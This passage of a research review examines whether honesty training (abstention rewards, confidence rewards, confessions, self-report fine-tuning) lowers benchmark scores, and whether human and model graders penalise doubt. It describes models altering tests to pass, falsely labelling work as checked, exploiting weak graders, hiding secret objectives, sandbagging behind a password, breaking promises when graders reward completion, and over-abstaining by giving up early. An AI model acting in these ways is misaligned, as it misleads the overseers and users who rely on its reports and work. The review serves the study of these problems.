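| Qwen2.5 7B without documents | 22.7% | 28.6% | 18.6% | 61.4% | 70.6% | 12.9% |

Models trained with TruthRL were about 6 to 10 points less accurate than the same models trained for accuracy alone. Compared with the original models, they lost 1 to 4 points in three settings and gained almost 7 in the fourth, Llama with documents. Accuracy-only training gained 14.5 points in that setting, so learning to abstain roughly halved the gain. Comparing a released model with its predecessor shows only the net change, so a reader could conclude that learning to abstain had not reduced accuracy.

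Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining, using Llama on CRAG with documents. With 0.5 points for an abstention, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. This reward lowered its error rate from 19.4% to 15.8% and its accuracy from 56.6% to 50.5%. Deducting half a point for an abstention raised the error rate to 26.9% and accuracy to 57.7%.

### Rewarding a stated confidence

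A model can also express doubt without abstaining. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer every question and state its confidence. The reward was 1 point for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. In theory, this combination should not reduce accuracy.

The results were close to the theory. The researchers trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and made many of the questions uncertain by removing one or both of the relevant paragraphs. The untrained model got 39.7% right, compared with 63.0% after accuracy-only training and 62.1% after training with the confidence reward. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 after accuracy-only training and 0.03 with the confidence reward. On six other datasets, the model trained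 with the confidence reward was slightly more accurate than the accuracy-only model (56.2% against 53.9%), and its confidence gap was less than half as large.

Like the Brier score, a logarithmic score is proper, but Damani and colleagues point out that adding it to the correctness reward can favour wrong answers. Suppose a model is 50% sure of its best answer. If it gives that answer, it gains 0.5 points on average for correctness but loses 0.69 for stating its confidence truthfully, for a total of −0.19. If it gives an answer it knows is wrong and states 0% confidence, it gets 0. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty can never exceed 1, the value of a right answer.

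One variant had the best calibration, but its accuracy did drop significantly on subjects other than mathematics. Before training this variant with the confidence reward on mathematics, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned it on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty. They suspect that the fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it knew, which would be a loss of ability rather than a change in its willingness to answer.

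Mohamadi and colleagues trained their own version of the confidence method on MATH, and it got 88.7% right, compared with 88.5% for their baseline model. They then had it abstain whenever its confidence was below the threshold for a given penalty. At a penalty of 1, this performed almost as well as Reinforced Hesitation. At a penalty of 10, the confidence model answered only 42.7% of problems correctly, compared with 62.9% for the model trained with that penalty, while their error rates were nearly equal. The confidence model abstained on many problems where its answer was right but its stated confidence was below the required 91%. Mohamadi and colleagues developed Reinforced Hesitation and may have tuned it more carefully than the confidence method.

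Rewarding confidence clearly does less harm to a headline score based on plain accuracy. But Wei and colleagues argue that even a perfectly calibrated model gives wrong answers if it always answers. A user who ignores a note of 20% confidence is no better off than without it.

### Anchor and the model that learned only to decline

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) introduces two datasets that include questions with no answer because necessary information is missing. In the first, each problem gives a series of statements about restaurant prices, such as "a crab cake costs 17 dollars", and asks for the price of one dish. For half of the problems, the researchers removed a statement needed for the solution, which made "Unknown" the correct answer. "Unknown" is wrong for the other half, so abstaining earns no special credit.

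Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on the price problems. All three models, which had between 0.6 and 3 billion parameters, learned to reply "Unknown" every time, so they scored 100% on the unanswerable problems and 0% on the answerable ones. Because overall accuracy combines the two scores, it rose from 9.8% to 50.0% for Qwen2.5 3B even though the model gave the same reply to every problem.

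This happens because GRPO learns by comparing a model's attempts at the same problem. If every attempt at a hard problem is wrong, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. On the price problems, the models almost never found the right price by chance, while "Unknown" was easy to answer and right half the time. Liu and colleagues' method, Anchor, adds a correct worked solution to each group, so the model's attempts are always compared with at least one correct answer.

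With Anchor, Qwen3 1.7B reached 99.3% accuracy on both answerable and unanswerable problems. The other models improved less. Qwen2.5 3B reached 39.4% on answerable problems and 91.9% on unanswerable ones, and Qwen3 0.6B reached 22.9% and 98.3%. Another approach, starting with easier problems, raised Qwen2.5 3B to 99.0% on answerable problems but did not help the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B. Anchor also beat ordinary reinforcement learning for all three models on the second dataset, which contains yes-or-no questions about whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules.

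Anchor raised accuracy because these models had not yet learned the task and learned it from the worked solutions. The method needs a full correct solution for every training problem. A program can generate these for artificial puzzles, but writing them for most real questions would take a lot of work.

### Detecting over-abstention

A model over-abstains when it declines questions that it would answer correctly often enough to gain points. The accuracy required depends on the penalty for wrong answers, so a high abstention rate is not always a fault. The medical model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 99.6% of questions, but it needed 91% accuracy to gain points by answering, and no version of it reached that level even on the questions it chose to answer.

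Mohamadi and colleagues tested for over-abstention by measuring the baseline model's accuracy on the questions that a penalized model usually declined. On MATH, the penalty-1 model usually declined 154 problems. The baseline model got 34% of those right, compared with 88.5% of all problems, so the abstentions were mostly on problems worth skipping. The penalty-10 model usually declined 878 problems, and the baseline model got 75% of them right. Abstaining therefore lost many correct answers, but 75% is still below the 91% accuracy needed to justify answering at that penalty.

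Such averages can hide individual errors. On one logic puzzle, the baseline model was right every time, while the penalty-10 model abstained in 72% of its attempts. In one of these attempts, it followed the baseline model's reasoning but gave up a step before the solution. In 59% of the 44 abstentions the team analysed, the model cited time or effort ("This is taking too long"). This gives some support to the worry that a model rewarded for admitting it can't solve a problem may stop trying too soon. The baseline model is also only a stand-in for the penalized model. Forcing the penalized model to answer would show more directly what it could still solve.

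Wei and colleagues looked at the CRAG questions that almost no version of their model could answer. TruthRL abstained on 84.5% of these and got the rest wrong, while the model trained only for accuracy answered nearly all of them wrongly. This confirms that TruthRL abstains when it should, but doesn't show whether it also abstains on questions it could answer correctly.

A model may also abstain too often only on subjects that its fine-tuning didn't cover. The team trained another model by the older method, with "I don't know" as the label for any question it had failed 256 times. On CRAG with documents, this model was almost as accurate as the original Llama model. On GSM8K, it declined 91.3% of the math problems and got 2.4% right, while the original got 83.0% right. Some of this drop may be lost ability, since ordinary fine-tuning without "I don't know" labels also lowered the score, to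 16.3%. The model trained with TruthRL got 84.6% right and declined 2.7%.

A poor grader can also cause over-abstention. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers during training with a simple rule-based program, TruthRL learned to abstain on about 96% of questions. The program probably rejected right answers in unexpected wording, which made answering look riskier than it was. Similarly, when the MATH experiments tested models, 10 to 21% of the answers marked wrong differed from the reference only in notation.

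### Limits of small models and short answers

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The largest was Llama 3.3 70B, which Wei and colleagues trained with the TruthRL reward. Its average error rate on the four question sets fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while its accuracy barely changed, from 50.7% to 50.9%. GPT-5 had a higher error rate on the same questions (28.3%) but got about 65% right. There was no accuracy-only version of the 70B model for comparison, so the experiment cannot show how much accuracy a model of that size loses by abstaining.

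The effect also seems to shrink as models improve. On CRAG with documents, TruthRL cut wrong answers by 24 points for the 8B model but only 9 for the 70B model, which made fewer errors to begin with. The best current models can answer far more questions than either, and may have less to gain from abstaining on ordinary factual ones. Their confidence may also match their accuracy better or worse than it does in small models, which would change how many right answers they lose by abstaining. Mohamadi and colleagues mention another 2026 study, by Jha and colleagues, that varied the reward for abstaining on MATH and MedMCQA over a narrower range of penalties than theirs.

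The training was also much narrower than what developers use for commercial models. Each model was trained on one kind of question, usually with a prompt that invited it to say "I don't know". A commercial model is trained on many kinds of task at once, and some of the other rewards may favour a confident answer. It also has to recognize when to abstain even if the prompt doesn't invite it to.

Choosing whether to answer is unusually simple when questions have short, known answers, because the model can only be right, wrong or silent. In a long coding or research task, it can also finish part of the work, ask a question or hand over a doubtful result with a warning. A single penalty for wrong answers does not determine how to reward any of these. These rewards also do not check whether the model truthfully reports what it did. Teaching it to do so requires a different kind of training.

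## Training experiments on truthful reports of the model's own work

Several groups have trained models to report truthfully on their earlier answers. These groups usually measured honesty in detail but ordinary ability only briefly, so their experiments provide less evidence about headline scores than the abstention experiments do.

### Confessions and their separate reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a blog post about a research paper, describes a method in which the model first answers as usual. The developer then sends a system message (an instruction that does not come from the user) asking for a confession. In it, the model lists every instruction the answer should have followed, including unstated ones, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and mentions any doubts or difficult judgements.

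During training, the answer's reward depends on the usual mix of correctness, style, helpfulness and safety. A separate reward model scores the confession only on completeness and accuracy. Admitting a violation raises the confession's reward without affecting the answer's.

Suppose a model can't fix a bug, so it alters the test that reveals the bug. The grader doesn't notice and gives the answer 1 point. The model's confession then earns 1 point if it admits the trick and 0 if it hides it. Admitting the trick doesn't change the answer's score. With a single combined reward, admitting the trick could lose the model the answer's point, and it would learn to stay silent. Four OpenAI researchers, quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2026), compare the confession to an anonymous tip line, except that the informant can report itself and keep what it gained.

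In this example, a model that cheats and confesses gets as much reward as one that fixes the bug properly, and more than one whose answer says it couldn't fix the bug. The method therefore gives the model no incentive to stop cheating, and OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. The model should score about the same as before on a benchmark that marks only the answer.

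That expectation could be wrong, because training a model to confess might also make its answers more careful or worse. The best check is to compare the model with one trained the same way but without confessions. OpenAI trained such a control model, but its blog post gives no task scores for either model. In the post, OpenAI argues from the design of the rewards that confessions don't affect the main answer.

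### How often the model confessed

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess to misbehavior and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, hallucination, broken instructions and scheming. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. This wording suggests a share of all answers, not of violations. If the model broke instructions in half of its answers, it would have failed to confess to 8.8% of the violations. OpenAI's post also doesn't say how often the model would have confessed without the training, so the figure can't show how much the training helped.

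In one test, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. In its reasoning, the model wrote that exact counts would be hard and that it should approximate. It then labeled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)", as if it had counted. In its confession, it admitted that the sentences didn't have the required lengths. A grader who trusted the labels would have marked the letter correct.

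When the model failed to confess, it had usually misunderstood an ambiguous instruction or hadn't noticed its mistake. Confession training can't do much about these failures. If a model misreads a test log and believes everything passed, it will repeat the error in its confession.

The confession grader doesn't need to know in advance whether the model broke a rule. OpenAI argues that this works because a true account supported by evidence is easier to produce than an invented one that convinces the grader. This assumption may hold less well for models that are better at inventing consistent stories.

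In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit this grader, and its answers received higher marks even as a stronger evaluator found that they were getting worse. Over the same period, the confessions improved until the model admitted nearly all of its violations. Counting every confessed failure as a failure would have given a lower and more accurate score than the weak grader's marks.

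OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept, trained with relatively little computation and data.

### Self-report fine-tuning

A much smaller experiment did measure ordinary ability. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations, using a method they call self-report fine-tuning. Each of 385 high-school questions appears twice, once with a correct answer from the assistant and once with a false one. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant always replies truthfully. The training covers both of the assistant's turns, so the model learns to give false answers half the time as well as to admit them.

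Li and colleagues tested whether admitting small factual errors would lead the model to admit something more serious. They gave it four long tasks, each with a secret objective that it was told to keep confidential. In one, the model had to book travel for a group of visitors while secretly favouring American Airlines, even though its flights were far more expensive. Afterwards, an interrogator asked the model whether it had a secret objective.

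The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective. After fine-tuning, the model nearly always admitted it when it had one and almost never claimed one when it had none. Its F1 score, which combines the share of secret objectives detected with the share of admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the secret objective, depending on the task, compared with none for the original model. The fine-tuned model still pursued its secret objectives as successfully as before.

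Some of the gain may come from the fine-tuned model being less likely to follow system instructions in general, including the instruction to keep a secret. Li and colleagues tested this with 247 unrelated conflicts between a system instruction and a user's request. GPT-4.1 followed the system instruction in 72% of cases and the fine-tuned model in 61%. They think this difference contributed to the result but is unlikely to explain all of it.

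On three difficult benchmarks, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the fine-tuned model did not score significantly differently from GPT-4.1. It tended to imitate the short answers in its training data and skip the reasoning, which lowered its performance until a prompt told it to reason step by step. An evaluator who left out this instruction might have concluded that honesty training had made the model less capable.

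### Wrong answers as a side effect

The benchmark scores were unchanged even though the fine-tuned model had a serious fault. On 400 new questions similar to those in its training data, it gave false answers 39% of the time. It was honest about this when asked, correctly reporting whether its answers were true 96% of the time, but few users would want a model they have to ask whether its answers are true.

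Chaurasia, Tan and Li, two of whom had worked on the original method, tried to remove this fault in 2026 by replacing the invented false answers with mistakes GPT-4.1 already made. To collect these, they asked it each question in MMLU-Pro ten times and kept the questions it got right between 40% and 80% of the time. They then trained two versions on the same questions, one using the model's own mistakes as the false answers and the other using wrong answers it had never given.

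The researchers tested both versions on SimpleQA questions that the original model answers correctly. The version trained on foreign mistakes got 48% of them wrong, compared with 11% for the version trained on its own mistakes. A model fine-tuned with the original 2025 recipe got 43% wrong, so the fault extends well beyond high-school questions. The post gives two error rates for the original GPT-4.1, "essentially 0%" in its introduction and 9% in its results. The higher rate may reflect questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time. Measured against either rate, training the model on its own mistakes did much less harm than training it on foreign ones.

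The likely cause is that half of the first answers in the training data are false, and the training teaches the model to produce them. When the model would never have given these answers itself, it learns to give false answers to questions it could have answered correctly. Training on its own mistakes changes the model much less, because it already gives those answers at times. Unlike the models in the abstention experiments, which declined questions, this model gives more wrong answers.

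The safer version, trained on its own mistakes, was also less honest outside its training data. In one test, a system prompt told the model to argue for an answer and conceal any mistake in it, and the researchers then asked whether the answer was true. The model trained on foreign mistakes disowned wrong answers more often than right ones, by 48 percentage points. The difference was only 5 points for the safer version, about the same as for the original GPT-4.1. On two of the tasks with secret objectives, the model trained on foreign mistakes detected nearly all of them and the safer version far fewer. Chaurasia and colleagues therefore regard their attempt as a negative result. They used only one base model and mostly one training run per version.

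### Why the false first answers matter

Most of the benefit disappeared when Li and colleagues trained the model only on the truthful second turn. They kept the false first answer in the conversation but did not train on it, so that the model would not learn to produce it. Detection fell sharply on two of the four tasks, and the interrogator recovered no details of the secret objective on any task.

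The reason seems to be that this training had almost nothing to correct, since the model's reports of whether an answer was true were already about 99% accurate before any fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues trained the model only to give false answers in the first turn, that accuracy fell to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. The honest second turn therefore had something to correct when they trained both turns together. They also restored part of the benefit by leaving the first turn untrained and adding an instruction to answer falsely.

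The training also works better when the admissions match what the model believes. Li and colleagues chose questions from Humanity's Last Exam that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same answer. When they trained it to call that answer false, which was accurate but contradicted its belief, most of the wider gain in honesty disappeared. Training it to call the answer true restored much of the gain. This fits the definition of honesty as saying what one believes.

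The model's belief in its answers doesn't fully explain the follow-up's result, though. If the model learns little from disowning answers it believes, training on mistakes it made only occasionally should work better than training on mistakes it made most of the time. Chaurasia and colleagues compared the two in GPT-4.1 and found nearly the same weak effect. They also found that the model rejected other wrong answers as often as the version trained on mistakes that weren't its own, at 89%, so it hadn't merely learned to disown whatever it had said itself. Both tests were small, and the cause remains unknown.

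A developer can avoid the side effect by keeping the fine-tuned model away from users. Li and colleagues had the original GPT-4.1 do the tasks, then questioned the fine-tuned copy about the transcripts. On the main question about secret objectives, the F1 score fell only from 0.98 to 0.90, although the copy revealed fewer details on one of the tasks. Because the deployed model is unchanged, its benchmark scores stay the same and its answers to users become no more honest.

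### Anthropic's comparison of honesty techniques

To avoid teaching the model to lie, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic put it in situations where it was already inclined to. They wrote about 10,000 system prompts that encouraged deception, such as one telling a car-repair assistant to play down dangerous faults. In the training examples, the assistant admits either that it has these instructions or that its previous reply was dishonest.

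They tested the method in five settings unrelated to the training data. Two used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as released. The others used models the team had fine-tuned to lie or withhold information, for instance by following a secret encrypted instruction and denying that the instruction existed. The average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52% after fine-tuning with the method, and to 65% when the prompt also called for honesty. Fine-tuning on unrelated data, such as code or web text, had a clearly smaller effect, so the improvement wasn't simply due to the models losing their ability to lie.

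Wang and colleagues also tried to create a separate honest mode, somewhat like a confession, by marking certain replies with a special label and training the model to be honest in them. This did no better than training the assistant to be honest in general, and the model still sometimes lied in its honest mode. The result casts some doubt on the idea that a separate output will stay honest when the main answer isn't. But the comparison with confessions is imperfect, because OpenAI used reinforcement learning with a separate reward, while Wang and colleagues trained the model to imitate written examples.

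They report no general ability benchmark, but one of their settings uses mathematics problems. They trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to solve these at the level of a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, and they count hiding the ability as dishonesty. Honesty training or an honesty prompt improved the model's results when the password was absent, and the best combination recovered 58% of the unlocked model's performance. Making a model more honest can therefore raise its score if it has been hiding what it can do.

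The team had created that concealment on purpose, and Marks and Nanda (2026) caution that models specially trained to lie may not resemble naturally dishonest ones. They instead studied Qwen3 models, whose developer trained them to censor politically sensitive topics. These models often make false statements about the Tiananmen protests, for example, but sometimes answer correctly. A more honest model would also be more accurate on such questions.

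Some of the benefit may be available without training. For the model with a hidden goal, Wang and colleagues found that asking a question four times with an honesty prompt produced at least one honest reply about as often as their best method did in a single attempt. The auditor still has to work out which reply is honest, but the model's abilities are unaffected.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

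All of these methods define honest behaviour with graders or examples, and a model might learn to satisfy the grader without becoming honest in general. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI had already run into this problem in September 2025, when they trained models against covert behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

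Højmark and colleagues, from the same two organisations, then measured how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader wants. To change that belief, they first fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents describing a world in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. The documents describe only what each party wants, never how a model behaves, so they give the model no behaviour to imitate.

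The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise they had made to a supervisor. They repeated this about 300 times for each condition, using two checkpoints (versions saved during training) from a run that made OpenAI's o3 more capable. The table shows how often each one broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
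|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78 as training continued. The later checkpoint often made the choice explicit in its written reasoning. Before it read any documents, it broke the promise about as often as in the 87% condition, so its default was already to finish the task. These checkpoints had no safety training, and the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

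The researchers did not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because the model might not believe it, or might recognise a test and do whatever it thought the evaluator wanted. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 identified such a prompt as a test and wrote the code the user preferred.

They also checked that the method doesn't attribute everything to the grader. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party (graders, users or OpenAI's leadership), then gave each version documents about coding style. On a set of short Python tasks, each version followed the party it had learned to please. In another test, a version trained to cheat was more responsive to the grader than the ordinary model was, with an average shift of 86 percentage points compared with 33.

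The promise experiment suggests that good results from honesty training may hold only where the model believes a grader rewards honesty. The same model could pass an honesty test and then report unfinished work as done on a task that seems to reward completion. Confessions might have the same problem. In the weak-grader experiment, OpenAI concluded that the model had learned to admit its tricks because admitting them was the best way to earn the confession's reward. No result in OpenAI's post shows whether the model would still confess if it believed that the confession grader preferred a report of no misconduct.

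The size of the effect in other models is uncertain. Højmark and colleagues limit their findings to the kinds of task they tested, mostly coding. The trend across o3's training also varied between tasks. Unnoticed differences between the sets of documents could have made one party more persuasive than the other.

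## Whether human and model graders mark down doubt

Even if honesty training doesn't change what a model gets right, graders may rate its answers lower when they express doubt. Many headline scores come from human votes, expert checklists or another language model acting as judge, rather than from automatic marking, and these scores depend on wording as well as content.

### Where a preference for confidence can enter

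On a leaderboard based on votes, a model's Elo rating predicts how often users will prefer its answers. On the usual scale, a model that leads by d points should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes. A lead of 25 points, enough to separate the top companies' models on Arena, means winning only 53.6% of the votes. If two models were equally good but one lost 4 votes in every 100 by admitting doubt, it would fall more than 25 points behind. Voters often can't check the answers, so they may treat confidence as a sign of correctness.

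With a rubric, an answer's score depends on which of the experts' criteria it meets. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with physician-written rubrics that cover qualities such as accuracy, communication and completeness. A hesitant answer could lose points on a criterion such as "gives a clear recommendation" but would gain them on one such as "says that the diagnosis is uncertain". OpenAI wants its models to explain uncertainty without overstating their confidence, so a rubric that matched this aim would reward some doubt.

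Model judges can compare two answers, apply a rubric or check an answer against a reference. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists benchmarks, training data and product quality checks among their uses. It also cites earlier findings that they favour longer answers, the answer shown first, and answers from their own model family.

Developers also use reward models to score answers during training. A reward model that gives confident answers higher scores can train a language model to overclaim.

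### Human raters

Human raters seem to dislike doubt more than they like certainty. In the preference data that *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined, raters chose plain statements 9% more often than ones that stressed their certainty, but they were biased against expressions of doubt. Some of this bias may be reasonable, because the answers in such data can differ in quality as well as tone, and an answer that begins "I'm not sure" may be wrong more often.

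*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added expressions of doubt or certainty to answers without changing whether they were correct. Human judges based their verdicts on correctness and showed no bias against doubt. However, they were deciding whether an answer was correct, which is a narrower question than which answer they prefer.

People who have to estimate whether an answer is correct may rely more on its tone. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people, about 42 in each of five conditions, rated messages from an AI helper on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated hedged messages 56.1 for likely correctness, compared with 67.3 for messages in the "described" condition. The gap in apparent confidence was larger, at 58.5 against 85.7. The conditions may have differed in more than wording, so tone may not explain the whole gap. Messages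 that sounded confident also didn't always rate well for correctness. In a condition with a visible board, they scored 83.3 for confidence but only 53.7 for likely correctness.

People can also respond well to appropriate doubt. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites a study in which users had more trust, were more satisfied and did better at their tasks when responses expressed appropriate uncertainty than when they were overconfident. It also cites a study in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made users less likely to rely on wrong suggestions. A person who votes on a single answer and never learns whether it was right has less chance to notice these benefits.

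### Reward models

The reward model tested in *Relying on the Unreliable* gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements that stressed certainty 0.82, and statements that expressed doubt −1.86. Only the differences between these scores matter. A model trained on them would learn to avoid stressing certainty and, even more, to avoid expressing doubt. The same study found that models trained on human preferences stressed certainty more often than they expressed doubt, while models without this training did the opposite.

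Numerical confidence has a similar effect. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) gave reward models identical answers with different confidence scores attached. The models consistently gave higher rewards when the confidence score was higher, even for answers that raters had rejected. Unlike a proper scoring rule, such a reward model encourages language models to overstate their confidence.

These results are two years old, but newer graders still have related faults. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested graders for 12 biases, including a bias towards assertive answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, were highly susceptible to several of these biases.

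### Model judges with a reference answer

Graders can mark down a hesitant answer even when they have a reference answer to check it against. The 2024 study of expressions of uncertainty asked model judges to compare answers with a reference and mark them correct or incorrect. This table shows how two of Meta's Llama 3 models judged 1,000 GPT-4 answers that human annotators had already checked. It compares the original wording with versions that expressed certainty or doubt.

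| Judge and wording | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 95.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, certain | 90.1% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, doubtful | 47.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, original | 94.8% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, certain | 94.4% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, doubtful | 91.8% | 76.2% |

The small judge rejected more than half of the correct answers when they expressed doubt. It also rejected more of the wrong ones, but only because it rejected more answers of every kind. The true accuracy was 84.4% (844 of 1,000 answers). Based on the rates in the table, the small judge would have measured accuracy at about 88% with the original wording and 42% with doubt, and the larger judge at about 85% and 81%. Even a four-point loss could change a model's rank on a close leaderboard.

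Doubt also affected comparisons between two answers. When the researchers added doubt to a stronger model's answers, judges switched their preference to the weaker model's in over 30% of cases.

A judge's set-up can reduce the effect. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one candidate answer sound more assertive and measured how far the verdicts moved towards it. They moved 4 to 11 percentage points in the baseline set-up and 8 to 14 in a set-up called SCoT, but at most 2 in one called PBP. In the baseline set-up, 48 to 67% of the judges' written explanations were in line with the assertive wording, compared with 18 to 26% under PBP.

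### Six model reviewers and 504 papers

The most detailed recent experiment concerns peer review. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write a confident version and a hesitant version of each of 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a major AI conference. They told it to keep the scientific content the same. Six models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10.

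| Reviewer | Confident version higher | Hesitant version higher | Same score | Average, confident | Average, hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 39% | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 55% | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% | 6.1 | 5.3 |

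All six models scored the confident version higher, by 0.1 to 0.8 points on average. These differences are no larger than the usual variation when the same model reviews the same paper repeatedly, but they are consistently in the same direction and can change decisions. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version for 21.0% of the papers and only the hesitant version for 2.8%.

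Again, expressing doubt lowered scores more than expressing certainty raised them. All six reviewers scored the hesitant versions significantly lower than the original papers, but only two scored the confident versions significantly higher. In a further test with three of the reviewers, adding hedges such as "may" or "appears" to the confident versions lowered the scores that all three gave. Removing words that stressed certainty had a smaller effect, which was significant only for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

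The hesitant versions were extreme, with 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words compared with 1.5 in the originals. They also added doubt throughout the paper, whether or not the evidence called for it. Honesty training should ideally add doubt only where the model has reason for it, so these results may overstate how much graders would mark down a model trained that way. The hesitant versions kept most of the original content, according to automatic checks, but a careful reviewer could still read "appears to improve" as a weaker claim than "improves".

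On the original papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human reviewers more closely than they agreed with each other, yet it had the most lopsided preference for confident writing. An evaluator who checks a model judge only against human scores could therefore miss this bias.

### Judges without a reference answer

A judge can encourage guessing even if it has no preference about tone. Without a reference answer, it may accept a wrong answer because it is plausible. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a rejected answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns 0.85. If the judge accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones, a model with probability p of being right earns p + f(1 − p) on average by answering. Answering then pays whenever

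p > (0.85 − f) / (1 − f).

A perfect judge sets the threshold at 85%, but one that accepts half of the wrong answers lowers it to 70%.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found this effect in training. When "I don't know" earned a credit of 0.85, a model trained with an answer key abstained on 38% of questions and got 16% wrong, while a model trained with a Qwen judge that had no key abstained on 17% and got 33% wrong. In a second set of results, the Qwen judge again led to less abstention and more errors, but an OLMo judge nearly matched the key.

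A much stricter Qwen judge cut wrong answers in the first set to 4%, but it also cut right answers from 50% to 33%. A developer who replaces an answer key with a model judge may therefore have to choose between too much guessing and too much abstention.

### Corrections for length and tone

Evaluators already adjust some scores for length, because longer answers can meet more criteria and model judges tend to favour them anyway. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.6 Terra's answers averaged 3,618 characters, and it scored 62.4 before the length adjustment and 57.7 after it, according to the tracking site LLM Reference. When users vote between answers, a statistician can estimate how much length and formatting affect their choices, then compare the models as if those features were equal.

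The same method could adjust for expressions of doubt, but it would also remove credit for doubt that helped the user. A safer approach is to grade the content with those expressions removed, then grade separately whether the stated confidence was justified.

Another option is to correct the judge. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes warning a judge about a bias in advance, or having it criticize its verdict and judge again. Its test for confidence bias pairs wrong answers in assertive wording with right answers in hesitant wording. A judge that always chose the hesitant answer would get a perfect score on these pairs, so a fair test also needs pairs in which the confident answer is right.

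### The GPT-6 Luna update of 29 October 2026

These effects are hard to separate in a released model, as OpenAI's update of GPT-6 Luna shows. OpenAI wanted the update to make answers from Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, shorter and less flattering. The news site Infobae reported the results from OpenAI's addendum to the model's system card.

| | 7 October version | 29 October version |
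|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, length-adjusted | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |
| Average length in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |

Factual error rates also rose on all six of OpenAI's measures but stayed below those of GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. OpenAI showed the error rates only in a chart, so the size of the increase is unclear.

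The 3.05-point drop on MentalHealthBench is unlikely to be due to chance. The new version's score has a standard error of about 0.97. If the old version's standard error was similar and the two scores were independent, the drop would be about 2.2 times its own standard error.

The published scores don't show how much the more honest tone affected the results, because length and factual reliability changed at the same time. Graders might have preferred the warmer answers. The shorter answers might have left out advice that earned points, and the length adjustment would not necessarily make up for a missing warning or question. The additional factual errors could also have lowered the scores directly, since HealthBench's rubrics assess accuracy.

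These results also don't show that the new version was more honest, because a model can stop flattering its users and still present guesses as facts. The higher error rates show that it became less reliable, but not whether its honesty changed. Tests of deception would be more relevant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for the 7 October version, lists several, including one with a broken search tool.

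An evaluator could isolate the effect of tone by removing only the flattery from the 7 October version's answers and having the same graders score both sets. Shortening the original answers without changing their tone would show the effect of length. The evaluator could also check the facts in each set to confirm that the editing had not introduced errors. If neither edit changed the scores much, the extra factual errors would be the more likely cause of the decline.

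## Released models compared with their predecessors

In the training experiments, researchers could compare two copies of a model that differed only in their honesty training. For a commercial model, the public usually sees only the new release, its predecessor and a table of scores. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released on 28 May 2026, is unusually informative. Anthropic advertised the model's honesty and published many honesty tests alongside its benchmark scores. It also named a training change it had made because the previous model, Opus 4.7, had learned to be dishonest.

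### How Anthropic tested the honesty of Opus 4.8

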